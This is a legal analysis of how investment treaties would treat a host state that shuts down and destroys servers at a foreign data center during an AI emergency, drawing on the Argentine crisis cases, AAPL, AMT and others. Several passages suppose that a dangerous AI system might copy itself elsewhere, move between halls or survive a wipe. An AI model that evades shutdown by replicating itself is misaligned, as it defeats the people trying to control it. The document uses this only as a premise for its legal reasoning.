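Many newer treaties state the principle in an annex on expropriation. The 2004 and 2012 US model BITs, the templates for American negotiators, provide that non-discriminatory regulation to protect public health, safety or the environment is not an indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, limits the exception to measures whose impact is so severe in light of their purpose that they appear "manifestly excessive". The Philip Morris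 tribunal thought such provisions reflected general international law, so the same rule could apply to an operator suing under an older treaty. These provisions concern indirect expropriation, so they would not help a state that had taken the property for itself.

In the example, a good-faith order to cut the site's power on day 0 would probably fall within the host state's police powers. The expropriation claim over the power cut would then fail before the tribunal reached the necessity defense, so the state would not have to prove that the cut was "the only way" to stop the AI system.

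Destroying the servers would be harder to justify. If disconnecting or wiping them would have worked as well, their owner could argue that destruction was disproportionate. The host state would want evidence that its engineers had considered these alternatives at the time and had good reason to think the system might survive a wipe.

### Fair and equitable treatment

In *Saluka Investments BV v Czech Republic*, the expropriation claim failed, but the tribunal found, according to Brawn, that the state had breached Article 3 of the treaty, which promised fair and equitable treatment. Before the takeover, the government had helped other large banks with their bad loans but excluded IPB, and it had not dealt fairly with rescue proposals from the bank and its shareholders. The host state in the example could likewise have good grounds for its emergency order and still treat the operator unfairly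 before or after issuing it.

The operator can make this claim without having lost its whole investment, and the LG&E tribunal held that an investor need not prove bad faith. Lightfoot and colleagues report that almost 95 percent of investment treaties contain some version of the promise, though some versions are narrower than others. The US–Korea trade agreement, for example, ties it to the minimum standard that customary law guarantees to foreigners. In the Neer case of 1926, that standard required something like an outrage or bad faith. The Philip Morris tribunal thought the standard had broadened since then but that its precise content was still unsettled.

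#### Notice, reasons and urgency

A company can normally expect notice, reasons and a chance to respond before a regulator closes its business. But in an AI emergency, advance notice might give the AI system time to copy itself elsewhere, or give someone using it time to copy it.

Genin v. Estonia (2001) suggests that tribunals will make some allowance for urgency. Estonia's central bank revoked a commercial bank's license with immediate effect, without formal notice or a hearing. The tribunal criticized the procedure but found no breach. It accepted that the central bank was carrying out its statutory duties and that Estonia's political and economic transition justified close scrutiny of banks.

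Breaking local law does not automatically breach the treaty. In the ELSI case, an Italian official had found the mayor's requisition of Raytheon's factory in Palermo unlawful, but the International Court of Justice did not consider it arbitrary. The court described arbitrariness as a willful disregard of due process that shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of legal propriety.

An emergency excuses the government from a procedural step only while it prevents the government from taking that step. The host state may have had no time to explain itself on day 0, but by day 10 it could probably have given the operator written reasons. It could have described the danger and the conditions for reopening without revealing intelligence sources. The original emergency would be a poor excuse for still refusing to hear the operator's objections after day 30.

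A record of careful deliberation would help the host state but might not be enough. The LG&E tribunal found that Argentina's measures were not arbitrary, because the government had considered them and negotiated with investors before postponing tariff increases, but it still found the measures unfair.

#### Proportionality and promises to the investor

The operator could also argue that the shutdown covered too much of the site. If the AI system was running in one hall that engineers could isolate, closing every hall for 120 days would be hard to defend. The host state's case would be much stronger if the system could move between halls or if nobody knew where all its copies were.

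Specific assurances would strengthen the operator's claim. Argentina had attracted gas investors by guaranteeing that it would calculate tariffs in dollars, adjust them twice a year and compensate companies if it changed the system. The LG&E tribunal decided that Argentina "went too far" by completely dismantling this framework. But the tribunal also held that an investor can rely only on expectations that come from conditions the state offered at the time of the investment, are legally enforceable and take account of ordinary business risk.

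A brochure welcoming data centers would hardly meet these conditions, but a signed agreement promising continuous power, or a hearing before any disconnection, could. Such an agreement might also allow a claim under an umbrella clause, which requires a state to observe obligations it has entered into regarding investments. LG&E won on an umbrella clause too.

Even a signed agreement might not cover an AI emergency. The host state would argue that a promise of reliable power covered only ordinary supply problems and did not give the operator a right to keep a dangerous system running. It could also argue that a company hosting powerful AI systems should expect safety regulation, much as Methanex should have expected restrictions on chemicals.

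#### The delay after the danger

LG&E best supports the operator's claims about what happened after day 30 of the shutdown. The tribunal found it unfair that Argentina refused to resume tariff adjustments once conditions had returned to normal in April 2003. It also criticized Argentina for making the gas companies renegotiate their contracts and give up their claims or risk losing the contracts. The comparison would be very close if the host state refused to restore the operator's power until the operator dropped its treaty claim.

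A tribunal would be reluctant to blame inspectors for being thorough if they had to check thousands of machines for copies of the AI system. It would be less reluctant to blame the state if the inspectors had finished on day 45 and a ministry had then held the reopening order for two months. Delays in replacing the destroyed servers would also raise the question of whether the state had been right to destroy them.

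### Full protection and security

The promise of full protection and security clearly covers physical attacks on a data center. Lightfoot and colleagues interpret it as also forbidding the state to harm the investment. An operator could therefore invoke this promise if the police smashed its servers.

After the requisition in the ELSI case, workers occupied the factory, and the United States complained that Italy had failed to protect it. The International Court of Justice held that a promise to protect property did not guarantee that nobody would ever occupy or disturb it.

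Tribunals disagree about whether the promise of full protection and security extends beyond physical security. The Saluka tribunal said that it protects the physical integrity of an investment against the use of force. The tribunal in Azurix v. Argentina (2006) thought it could also cover the security of the wider investment environment. Neither case involved an intrusion into computers. Lightfoot and colleagues extend the promise to cyberattacks, including those in which state officials take part, but they describe this as a more novel use and cite no award that adopts it.

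An intrusion that disabled the cooling system and burned out the servers would cause physical damage, so it might be covered even on the narrow view. Coverage is less certain if the intrusion deleted an AI model but left the machines intact. The operator could argue that its stored data exists physically on the disks and that breaking into a computer is like breaking into a building.

The treaty's wording may make this argument harder. CETA refers to the physical security of investors and investments, while the US model BIT refers to the police protection that customary law requires. An operator suing under the US wording could at least respond that modern police forces investigate computer crime.

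This promise may add little to a claim for unfair treatment if the host state openly ordered the intrusion instead of letting others carry it out.

### If only foreign sites are disabled

A host state that disables two foreign data centers and leaves every domestic one running could break a promise of national treatment. Many treaties contain this promise, which requires the state to treat foreign investors no less favorably than domestic investors in like circumstances. Most-favored-nation clauses set a similar standard based on the treatment of investors from third countries. A foreign operator needs a treaty promise of this kind because the Methanex tribunal held that customary law generally allows a state to treat foreigners and its own nationals differently.

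The result depends largely on which domestic company the tribunal uses for comparison. Methanex wanted to compare itself with American producers of ethanol, a rival fuel additive. The tribunal compared it with American producers of methanol instead, because they were in the same business. American companies made up 47 percent of methanol producers in the United States, and the ban affected them in the same way, so the claim failed.

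The operator's best comparison would be with a domestic data center running the same AI system. If there was none, the fact that the government disabled only foreign sites would be weak evidence of discrimination. The operator would have a strong claim if the government merely sent inspectors to such a domestic center.

The host state might say it could inspect the domestic data center immediately, while someone abroad controlled access to the foreign-owned one. That could justify different treatment if it was true and mattered to safety. A general distrust of foreign owners would be a weaker reason. In Lauder v. Czech Republic (2001), the tribunal found a broadcasting regulator's conduct arbitrary because the regulator had acted out of fear of a foreigner's political influence on television.

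Tribunals also differ on whether an investor must prove discriminatory intent. The Methanex tribunal required proof that California had intended to favor domestic investors. The LG&E tribunal said that either discriminatory intent or effect could be enough. It found that Argentina had treated gas distributors worse than water and electricity companies, although LG&E had not proved that Argentina targeted it as a foreign investor. The US–Argentina BIT prohibited discriminatory measures in general terms, so an operator relying on a standard national treatment clause might not get the same result.

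Discrimination would also weaken the host state's answer to an expropriation claim, because the police powers principle and the newer treaty annexes protect only non-discriminatory measures. A tenant that had lost all its servers could then have a good claim even if the AI system had been dangerous.

### The operator's strongest claim

In the example, the operator's strongest claim is that the host state treated it unfairly between day 30 and day 120. The operator would not have to prove that it lost its whole investment, and it could accept that there had been an emergency, since the danger was over by then.

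This claim would cover at most about US$120 million of the operator's US$460 million in losses. To recover the rest, the operator would have to challenge the original order or the destruction of the servers, where the host state's safety arguments are much stronger. Proof that a domestic competitor kept running the same AI system would help most, because it would cast doubt on the government's reasons from day 0.

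## What do clauses on war and emergency losses add?

Many investment treaties contain a clause on losses from war, national emergency, civil disturbance and similar events. Such a clause could help the operator recover US$300 million for the destroyed servers, which are probably too small a part of the site for an easy expropriation claim. Some of these clauses require a state to pay for property its forces destroyed unnecessarily, even if the rest of the investment survived. Others only require it to treat foreign investors the same as everyone else.

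### Equal treatment or a duty to pay

Article IV(3) of the US–Argentina BIT, an example of the basic form, applies when investors suffer losses because of war, revolution, a "state of national emergency", civil disturbance or similar events. The clause does not require the host state to do anything about such losses, but if it does, it must treat the other state's investors at least as well as its own companies and those of third countries.

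If the host state in the example also destroyed servers at domestic data centers and paid their owners 60 percent of the value, it would owe the operator the same share, or US$180 million. The clause would not entitle the operator to any compensation if the state paid no one.

The extended form adds a duty to pay. Article 4 of the US–Bahrain BIT, signed in 1999 and in force since May 2001, begins with a promise of equal treatment. It then requires restitution or compensation if the state's forces or authorities requisition all or part of an investment, or if they destroy all or part of it and the destruction "was not required by the necessity of the situation".

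The arbitration scholar Schreuer points out in *The Protection of Investments in Armed Conflicts* that necessity matters only for destruction. A state that requisitions property in one of these emergencies must pay even if it had no choice.

The "necessity of the situation" test also differs from customary necessity. It concerns the destruction of particular property, and Article 4 does not contain the words "only way" or exclude a state that helped cause the emergency.

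### How CMS and LG&E read the basic clause

Two tribunals considered Article IV(3) after Argentina's crisis. CMS, an American company that owned almost 30 percent of an Argentine gas pipeline company, complained about the same changes to the tariff system as LG&E. According to ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. The Argentine Republic* (2005), the tribunal held that the clause sets a minimum by requiring any measures to offset or reduce losses to be non-discriminatory, but "does not derogate from the Treaty rights". CMS could therefore still rely on the treaty's other promises. The tribunal found that Argentina had not discriminated against CMS.

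The LG&E tribunal also found no breach of Article IV(3), because Argentina had applied its measures "across the board". But it used the clause to support Argentina's defense, reasoning that the two states had listed national emergency as a separate category of exceptional circumstances, which was consistent with the tribunal's broad reading of the essential security clause in Article XI. LG&E had argued that Article IV(3) did not cover economic crises and did not authorize a state to suspend investors' protections.

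The CMS reading fits the text better. Article IV(3) concerns measures that a state adopts "in relation to such losses" and does not mention suspending the treaty's other obligations. A host state that had paid no one after an AI emergency could use the clause to show that it owed nothing for unequal compensation, but could not easily use the clause to defeat a claim for unfair treatment.

### Proving who destroyed the property

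AAPL v. Sri Lanka shows how hard it can be to win under an extended clause. It was the first ICSID case in which an investor relied only on a treaty, without an arbitration agreement with the state. AAPL, a Hong Kong company, held about 48 percent of Serendib Seafoods, which ran a shrimp farm in eastern Sri Lanka. On 28 January 1987, during the civil war, a government task force took over the farm in an operation against Tamil rebels. The buildings were destroyed and the shrimp were lost. AAPL blamed the task force, which it also accused of killing 21 employees, and claimed more than US$8 million under Sri Lanka's treaty with the United Kingdom.

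As ICSID's *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. v. Republic of Sri Lanka* (1990) records, the tribunal required AAPL to prove three things under the extended clause:

- Government forces, and not the rebels, had caused the destruction.
- They had caused it outside combat, an extra condition that the US–Bahrain treaty does not contain.
- They could reasonably have avoided it.

AAPL failed on all three. Neither side could show who had destroyed the farm or under what conditions. The tribunal classified the whole operation as combat, although it did not accept the officers' account of fierce resistance at the farm itself.

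AAPL nevertheless won on full protection and security. Serendib's managing director had repeatedly offered to remove any employee whom the security forces distrusted. Ten days before the raid, the officer coordinating security in the area had said he had no such concerns. The tribunal held that the government should at least have tried this peaceful option before attacking. It also observed that Sri Lanka had produced no results from any investigation, although government forces had controlled the farm for two weeks after the raid.

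The majority awarded US$460,000 for AAPL's share of the tangible assets. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *20 Years of Investment Treaty Jurisprudence* (2010), the dissenting arbitrator, Samuel Asante, thought AAPL had not proved that government forces were responsible. Even if they were, he thought damages should not have exceeded the US$300,000 that AAPL had invested in shares.

An operator could use this reasoning if the government had ignored its offer to isolate the AI system or suspend a suspected engineer. The host state might again answer that warning the operator was too risky, but it could not make that argument if officials had already been discussing the danger with the operator for weeks.

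#### Soldiers acting on their own

In AMT v. Zaire, nobody doubted that soldiers had been involved. AMT, an American company, owned 94 percent of SINZA, which made batteries and sold consumer goods in Kinshasa. Soldiers looted SINZA's premises in September 1991. SINZA reopened its shops the following February but closed them permanently after a second looting in January 1993. AMT claimed about US$21.6 million.

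According to ICSID's *American Manufacturing & Trading, Inc. v. Republic of Zaire* (1997), Zaire did not dispute the damage but argued that it had treated AMT no worse than anyone else, because it had compensated none of the victims. It also relied on a 1966 law that barred claims against the state for riot losses.

The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Zaire's failure to protect others did not excuse its failure to protect AMT, and that the treaty took precedence over the domestic law. Zaire had breached its duty of protection by taking no measures to secure the business. The tribunal also found Zaire responsible under a clause on losses from riots and acts of violence, without deciding who the looters were. This reading is more generous to investors than the one in CMS, where the tribunal treated a similar clause only as a promise of equal treatment.

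AMT had less success with the part of the clause on destruction by the state's forces. According to Schreuer, the tribunal considered that the looters had acted individually, without orders or organization, so "the army" had not destroyed the property.

An official order to destroy servers would satisfy this test much more easily. Looting could still matter during a long shutdown, because AI chips are valuable and easy to carry. If soldiers guarding the data center stole them, the operator would do better to rely on the full protection and security standard. The host state also could not escape a treaty claim by passing an emergency law that gave itself immunity.

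### Awards from Libya and Syria

The Austrian construction company Strabag has since won a claim under an extended clause. It was working on roads and other infrastructure in Libya when civil war broke out in 2011. According to ASU College of Law's *Libya's Foreign Investment Troubles*, its local business had to stop work, lost equipment to seizure, theft and destruction, and found military forces occupying several sites. Strabag brought its claim in 2015 under the Austria–Libya BIT, which requires payment for requisition and unnecessary destruction.

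IAReporter's *In Strabag v. Libya, arbitrators find violations of umbrella and war losses* reports that the arbitrators found Libya had breached the war-losses and umbrella clauses. They were unanimous on liability but disagreed about deducting advance payments Strabag had received for work it never finished. Libya Herald's *Libya loses appeal against subsidiary of Austrian construction company Strabag* (2022) reports that Libya failed to persuade the US courts to reduce the award.

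A war-losses clause does not always give the investor its best claim. In Cengiz v. Libya (2018), a Turkish builder whose construction sites were destroyed in the civil war invoked both the war-losses clause and the guarantee of full protection and security. The tribunal found a breach only of full protection and security, and UNCTAD lists an award of US$51.2 million out of the US$302.6 million claimed.

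UNCTAD's *Syrian Arab Republic* records an August 2020 award of about US$21 million to a Turkish investor in two Syrian cement companies, for breaches of the treaty promises on war losses and most-favored-nation treatment. The tribunal allowed the investor to use the most-favored-nation promise to claim the benefit of a more generous war-losses clause in another of Syria's treaties.

Some war-loss clauses require the state to compensate investors without proof that it was at fault. Koen (2023) finds that most-favored-nation promises substantially increase the number of investors who can rely on such clauses. A clause like this could help the operator more than the extended form, because the host state might have to pay even for servers that it had good reason to destroy.

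The operator would first have to find a suitable treaty. AAPL made a similar argument, pointing out that Sri Lanka's treaty with Switzerland had no war-losses clause to limit the state's duty of protection. The tribunal was not convinced that the Swiss treaty was more favorable. Some newer agreements, including CETA, also restrict investors' ability to rely on promises in other treaties.

### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers

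Drones damaged Amazon data centers in two Gulf states in early March 2026, during the Iran war. Amazon reported hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to one in Bahrain from a nearby strike, according to Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, alleging that data centers were supporting American military and intelligence operations. The sites were part of a US$5.3 billion investment in the region.

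The United States has a BIT with Bahrain but none with the UAE. A 2004 agreement between the two countries promotes trade and investment but contains no investor protections. Amazon therefore has no claim against the UAE under an American investment treaty. If it held the Emirati sites through a company in a third country, it could look to that country's treaty with the UAE.

The treaty protects Amazon in Bahrain, but Article 4 does not require Bahrain to pay for damage by Iranian drones, because the duty to pay covers only requisition or destruction by Bahrain's own forces or authorities. But if Bahrain compensated local companies for comparable war damage, it would have to treat Amazon equally well.

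Amazon might also argue that Bahrain had failed to protect the site. But the AAPL tribunal held that the duty of full protection and security does not make a state automatically liable for damage, so Amazon would need to show that Bahrain failed to take a reasonable step to prevent it.

The operator would be in much the same position if another state wiped or destroyed its servers without the host state's consent. Even a generous extended clause would not require the host state to pay for damage done by the other state's forces.

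### Would an AI emergency count?

No known award decides whether an AI emergency falls within a war-losses clause, so the answer depends on the clause's wording. The natural argument is that an AI emergency is a "state of national emergency". That phrase is not limited to fighting, and the LG&E tribunal applied it to an economic and social collapse. It would fit well if an AI system were attacking hospitals or the power grid across the country.

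A danger confined to one data center is a harder case, because a tribunal might doubt that it was national, especially if daily life continued as usual and the government never told the public about it. The tribunal might also read "state of national emergency" as requiring a formal declaration. But the LG&E tribunal distinguished the actual crisis in Argentina from the emergency law, which the government kept extending. On that approach, a declaration would be useful evidence, but neither necessary nor sufficient.

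The operator could also rely on the words "similar events", which both the US–Argentina and US–Bahrain treaties contain. The host state might object that a technical fault in a computer system is not similar to the other listed events, which are wars and public disturbances. The Austria–Libya treaty leaves less room for this objection because its clause also covers acts of God and force majeure.

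The host state would find it awkward to avoid the war-losses clause by denying that there was an emergency, because its main defense would be that a grave danger had forced it to act. The operator would have to accept that there was an emergency to rely on the clause, but it could plead the clause as an alternative, as AAPL did, and continue to dispute the danger in its main claim.

### Who pays for the servers?

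Under a basic clause, the operator would bear the US$300 million loss unless the host state had compensated someone else or had broken another promise. Under an extended clause like Article 4 of the US–Bahrain BIT, the result would depend on whether the host state needed to destroy the servers.

The answer may differ between machines. If the AI system could have reached only servers worth US$100 million, the host state might justify destroying those and still owe US$200 million for the rest. If disconnecting or wiping the machines would clearly have been enough, the state would owe the full US$300 million.

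The burden of proof could decide the case. The AAPL tribunal placed it on the investor, which Schreuer considers unreasonable. He thinks a state that uses military force should have to justify it. His argument is even stronger for an AI emergency, in which all the evidence of what the system could do might be held in secret by the government. An operator that had to prove the destruction unnecessary might lose only because it could not see the government's technical assessment.

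The operator could avoid the question of necessity by showing that the host state had requisitioned the servers before destroying them. The state's taking control of the site might not count as requisition. In AAPL, the tribunal refused to call the occupation of the farm a requisition because there was no proof that the government had used it for its own benefit. The operator would have a much stronger argument if officials had removed the servers to study the AI system, or had used them to run their own defenses against it.

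Cutting the power is neither requisition nor destruction, so the duty to pay would not cover most of the operator's US$160 million in lost revenue. The operator could still try to recover any revenue it lost because the servers no longer existed.

An essential security clause elsewhere in the treaty might also override the war-losses clause's protection. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, prevents this by stating that its security clause does not affect the right to compensation for requisition and unnecessary destruction. The experts in CMS disputed the meaning of the security clause in the US–Bahrain BIT. An operator in Bahrain could therefore prove that the state had destroyed its servers unnecessarily and still have to argue about whether the state was entitled to decide for itself if the destruction was necessary.

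## Why did the first tribunals disagree about Argentina's crisis?

Four American energy companies, CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra, sued Argentina under the US–Argentina BIT over largely the same measures affecting gas investors. In each case, Argentina argued that an economic and social emergency had forced it to act, so both customary necessity and the essential security clause in Article XI of the treaty protected it. Three tribunals rejected this defense, but the LG&E tribunal accepted it for a period of nearly seventeen months.

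After an AI emergency, the host state's lawyers would cite LG&E, and the operator's lawyers would cite the other three cases. Each side would have to explain why tribunals that applied the same treaty to the same crisis reached opposite results.

### The crisis

From 1991, Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar. This reassured foreign investors, but it left the government little room to respond when the dollar rose and Brazil, Argentina's main trading partner, devalued its currency. Martinez, in *Understanding the Debate over Necessity*, blames much of the crisis on these rigid policies and adds that higher public spending made it worse. A four-year recession began in 1998.

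In July 2001 the stock market plunged and the government cut salaries by 13 percent, which led state workers in Buenos Aires to strike for 48 hours. In the last three months of the year, the central bank lost US$11 billion, or 40 percent of its liquid reserves, according to the ICSID decision in LG&E. The banks lost a quarter of their deposits. On 1 December the government limited bank withdrawals to 1,000 pesos a month.

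Protests, riots and looting followed, and dozens of people died. The government imposed a curfew. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December, and Argentina had five presidents in two weeks. It also defaulted on its debt. Unemployment had reached almost 25 percent, nearly half the population lived in poverty, and one person in four could not afford enough food. Hospitals were running short of basic supplies.

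Eduardo Duhalde became president on 1 January 2002. On 6 January, Congress passed an emergency law that officials had drafted in six days. The law ended the fixed exchange rate and changed the terms under which gas companies operated.

### What the gas investors lost

When Argentina privatized its gas network in 1992, it set gas tariffs in dollars and adjusted them twice a year in line with US producer prices. This caused trouble well before the crisis peaked. By January 2000, US prices were rising and Argentine prices were falling, so the formula would have raised gas tariffs during a recession. The gas companies agreed to wait six months for the increase, and in July they agreed to wait until mid-2002. Argentina's ombudsman challenged the July agreement, and a judge suspended it in August. The gas regulator allowed no further adjustments.

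CMS began its arbitration in July 2001 over these missing adjustments alone. The emergency law did far more damage by abolishing the adjustments and converting the dollar tariffs into pesos at the old rate of one to one. The peso then fell to between 3 and 3.6 to the dollar. A gas company that had charged US$10 for a service now charged 10 pesos, worth about US$3. The regulator froze tariffs at that level, and Argentine courts blocked several later attempts to raise them.

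CMS owned part of TGN, a pipeline company whose foreign debts remained in dollars. According to ICSID's *Award* (2005) in the CMS case, CMS estimated that TGN's domestic tariff revenue had fallen by nearly 75 percent and that its stake in TGN had lost 92 percent of its value. Argentina disputed the figures and blamed TGN for choosing to borrow abroad. It also pointed out that the emergency law didn't apply to gas exports, which brought in at least a quarter of TGN's revenue.

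All four tribunals found that Argentina had broken its promise of fair and equitable treatment. They disagreed about whether the crisis excused it.

### Four tribunals, seven arbitrators

Seven people filled the twelve seats on the four tribunals. Francisco Orrego Vicuña, a Chilean law professor, presided over CMS, Enron and Sempra. Marc Lalonde of Canada sat with him in CMS and Sempra.

Tatiana de Maekelt of Venezuela presided over LG&E, and each of her two colleagues also sat on a tribunal that ruled the other way. Judge Francisco Rezek, Argentina's appointee in both LG&E and CMS, had already sat in CMS. UNCTAD's *Enron v. Argentina* lists Albert Jan van den Berg, LG&E's appointee, among the Enron arbitrators. Neither man published a dissent in any of these cases.

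| | CMS (May 2005) | LG&E (October 2006) | Enron (May 2007) | Sempra (September 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Orrego Vicuña | De Maekelt | Orrego Vicuña | Orrego Vicuña |
| Other arbitrators | Lalonde, Rezek | Rezek, van den Berg | Van den Berg, Tschanz | Lalonde, Morelli Rico |
| Was an essential interest at stake? | Possibly | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Was there a grave and imminent peril? | Severe crisis, but short of total collapse | Yes, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 | No, events remained manageable | No, events remained manageable |
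| Were other means open? | Yes | Several versions of a recovery plan, but no alternative to having one | Yes | Yes |
| Did Argentina contribute to the crisis? | Yes, substantially | The investors had not proved it | Yes, substantially | Yes, substantially |
| Did Article XI make the defense easier? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Result of the defense | Failed | Succeeded for the period of the crisis | Failed | Failed |

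Even LG&E was only a partial victory for Argentina. Argentina had withheld tariff adjustments since 2000, and the tribunal held it liable for its breaches before December 2001 and after April 2003.

### How serious was the emergency?

Every tribunal accepted that the crisis was severe and that the government had to act. They differed on how close Argentina had come to collapse, and on how close a state must come before it can plead necessity.

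The CMS tribunal thought the government had good reason to act against "the danger of total economic collapse", but that the crisis, though severe, had not ended in collapse. It compared Argentina with other countries that had suffered recent economic crises and had renegotiated or postponed their obligations while keeping the essence of them intact.

The LG&E tribunal considered the crisis much more severe. It rejected the investors' description of it as a fluctuation in the business cycle, and found that economic, political and social failures together threatened the state's existence in December 2001. In its opinion, an economic crisis could be as serious as a military invasion.

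The tribunals sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. The LG&E tribunal treated the rapid succession of presidents as part of the evidence that the government was close to collapse. The Sempra tribunal called it an "orderly constitutional transition" because the country had followed its constitution through five presidencies and then held elections. Like the Enron tribunal four months earlier, it found no convincing evidence that events had become unmanageable.

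The tribunals also disagreed about the law. The LG&E tribunal held that an interest can be essential even if the state's existence does not depend on it. The Sempra tribunal asked whether the crisis had "compromised the very existence of the State and its independence", which is a much harder test to meet. If an AI system threatened to shut down hospitals in one region, the host state could easily show an essential interest under the LG&E test, but if the tribunal followed Sempra, the operator could reply that the state would have survived.

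The CMS tribunal's reasoning also has a gap. A peril is something that has not happened yet, so a state should not lose its defense because it acted in time to prevent the worst. The tribunal seems to have recognized this, because it said difficulties likely to lead to a total breakdown might justify a plea of necessity. But it had already accepted that Argentina was in danger of total economic collapse, and it explained little about why that danger was not enough.

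### Were other measures available?

Under customary international law, necessity protects a measure only if it was "the only way" to safeguard the essential interest. In CMS, economists had suggested alternatives, including adopting the US dollar as Argentina's currency and paying subsidies directly to the people or industries worst affected. The tribunal declined to choose the best policy. It rejected the defense because Argentina had other lawful options, even if they were costlier.

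The Sempra tribunal heard a fuller debate about whether Argentina had alternatives. Sebastian Edwards, an economist who gave evidence for Sempra, thought Argentina could have saved the fixed exchange rate with better policies in 2000 and 2001. Failing that, it could have adopted the dollar, or devalued the peso without converting contracts into pesos. Nouriel Roubini, Argentina's expert, considered adopting the dollar at the old rate undesirable and probably unfeasible. The tribunal did not decide between them. It found it hard to believe that Argentina had only one option, because governments had dealt with economic crises in many different ways.

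That reasoning would defeat almost any plea of necessity in an economic crisis, because economists can nearly always propose another policy. It also gives little weight to timing. Edwards preferred a policy that Argentina should have adopted before the crisis peaked. A government's failure to act a year earlier may show that it helped cause the emergency, but by December 2001 that policy was no longer an option.

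The LG&E tribunal focused on what the government could do in December 2001. Argentina had thousands of public-utility contracts and no time to assess them individually, so it changed them all at once and planned to renegotiate them later. The tribunal accepted this as a legitimate stopgap. It also thought it unreasonable to expect Argentina to raise gas tariffs in line with American inflation during the crisis. It held that Article XI entitles a state to choose a response even when several are available.

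The LG&E tribunal still had to address the "only way" requirement in customary law. It found that an economic recovery package was the only means of responding to the crisis and that any such package had to address utility tariffs, although Argentina could have drafted it in several ways.

Much therefore depended on how broadly each tribunal described the measure. The LG&E tribunal asked whether Argentina needed a general package of measures, while the CMS and Sempra tribunals asked whether it needed the particular measures it had chosen. In a data center case, the host state would want to describe its measure as stopping the AI system, while the operator would describe it as cutting power to the entire site and destroying US$300 million of servers. It is much easier to think of alternatives to the measure as the operator describes it.

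### Who caused the crisis, and who had to prove it?

The necessity defense under customary international law also fails if the state contributed substantially to its own emergency. The investors blamed Argentina's own policies for the crisis, while Argentina blamed events abroad, including financial crises in Asia and Russia, Brazil's devaluation and the strong dollar.

The CMS tribunal thought the crisis had both domestic and external causes, like most crises in a global economy, but it found Argentina's contribution substantial. It held no single administration responsible and traced the problems to the crisis of the 1980s and government policies in the 1990s. The Enron tribunal reached a similar conclusion, describing problems that had built up over a decade, as did the Sempra tribunal. Roubini thought external shocks had mostly triggered the crisis, but even he had acknowledged that budget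 deficits, accumulated debt and structural rigidities played some part.

These findings set a low threshold for substantial contribution. Few countries enter an economic crisis without earlier policy mistakes, so if a decade of ordinary economic policy counts, the exclusion will apply to nearly every country in crisis. The investors could respond that Argentina had gone beyond ordinary mistakes, because it had promised dollar tariffs under a fixed exchange rate and then run up debts that made the rate very hard to keep.

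The LG&E tribunal found that the investors "have not proved that Argentina has contributed" to the crisis. It also saw no serious evidence in the record that Argentina had done so, and thought the government had tried to limit the damage by all available means. It likewise observed that the investors had given no reason why a tariff freeze would not bring immediate relief.

Article 25 does not expressly assign the burden of proof. Because it prohibits a plea of necessity "unless" certain conditions exist, the natural reading is that the state must prove those conditions, including that its measure was the only way to protect an essential interest. The rule on contribution is an exclusion from the defense, so the investor arguably must prove that the state contributed to the crisis. The CMS tribunal did not have to decide who bore that burden because it was satisfied that Argentina had contributed.

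An operator would much prefer the state to bear this burden, because the government's files would hold most of the evidence about which warnings ministers received before day 0.

### Did Article XI change the test?

If Article XI contains the same conditions as customary necessity, a state that fails under Article 25 will also fail under the treaty. If Article XI is a separate rule, the state has a second and probably easier defense.

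The CMS tribunal accepted that a major economic crisis could fall within Article XI. It said it had to examine whether Argentina's plea met the conditions of both customary law and the treaty, but in practice it relied mostly on its earlier findings under Article 25. It did not separately consider whether the tariff measures were necessary to maintain public order, which Article XI also covers. This seems an obvious question, given that Argentina had riots and a curfew.

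The Enron and Sempra tribunals more explicitly took the definition of necessity and its conditions from customary law, because Article XI does not define it. Once the Sempra tribunal found that Argentina's defense failed under Article 25, it saw no need for a further review under Article XI. *Sempra Energy International v. Argentine Republic* (2011), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes this as equating the two defenses. *Major New Development in Argentine Crisis Case at ICSID* (Peterson, 2010) reports that an ICSID committee annulled Sempra's award in June 2010 because the tribunal had failed to apply Article XI.

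The Sempra approach has some merit, since customary law is the obvious place to look for the meaning of an undefined legal term. The investors also argued that they most need a treaty's protection during an economic crisis, so a tribunal should be careful not to read its exceptions too broadly. But the approach makes Article XI almost redundant, because Argentina could have pleaded customary necessity without it. The two governments presumably included the clause for a reason, and they left out the strictest conditions of Article 25.

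The LG&E tribunal began with the treaty and used general international law only where needed to interpret it. It found first that conditions in Argentina were serious enough for the state to rely on Article XI, and then that the measures were necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security. It then examined the conditions of Article 25 and found that they supported its conclusion.

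The tribunals also disagreed about the effect of a successful defense. The LG&E tribunal held that the investors had to bear the losses they suffered during the crisis. The CMS tribunal thought that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded.

### Facts, burden of proof or legal method?

After studying LG&E closely, the Sempra tribunal thought an important part of the disagreement lay in the "assessment of the facts", in addition to the legal interpretation of the treaty. Like the CMS and Enron tribunals, it was not persuaded that the crisis had been severe enough.

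The events can hardly explain the difference. Martinez quotes José Alvarez and Kathryn Khamsi, who called the facts of the four cases "practically identical". *The Argentine Crisis and Foreign Investors* (Alvarez and Khamsi, 2008) concentrates on how the tribunals interpreted the necessity defense. Alvarez had given expert evidence for the investors in both CMS and LG&E, so he was not neutral. But the Sempra tribunal also described the questions in LG&E as mostly identical to its own.

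The evidence varied from case to case. The CMS hearing took place in August 2004, LG&E's in January 2005 and Sempra's in February 2006, and each investor chose its own witnesses. Sempra's expert argued in detail that Argentina's policy mistakes caused the crisis, whereas the LG&E tribunal found no serious evidence of this in its record. Better evidence from LG&E might have changed the tribunal's view of Argentina's contribution to the crisis, but is less likely to have changed its view of the riots, the run on the banks or the hospitals.

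Argentina would still have lost in CMS if the tribunal had required the company to prove that Argentina contributed to the crisis, because the tribunal was convinced that it had. If the tribunal had instead judged the crisis to be as severe as the LG&E tribunal did, Argentina would have shown a grave peril to an essential interest. Its customary defense would still have failed, because it had other options and had contributed to the crisis.

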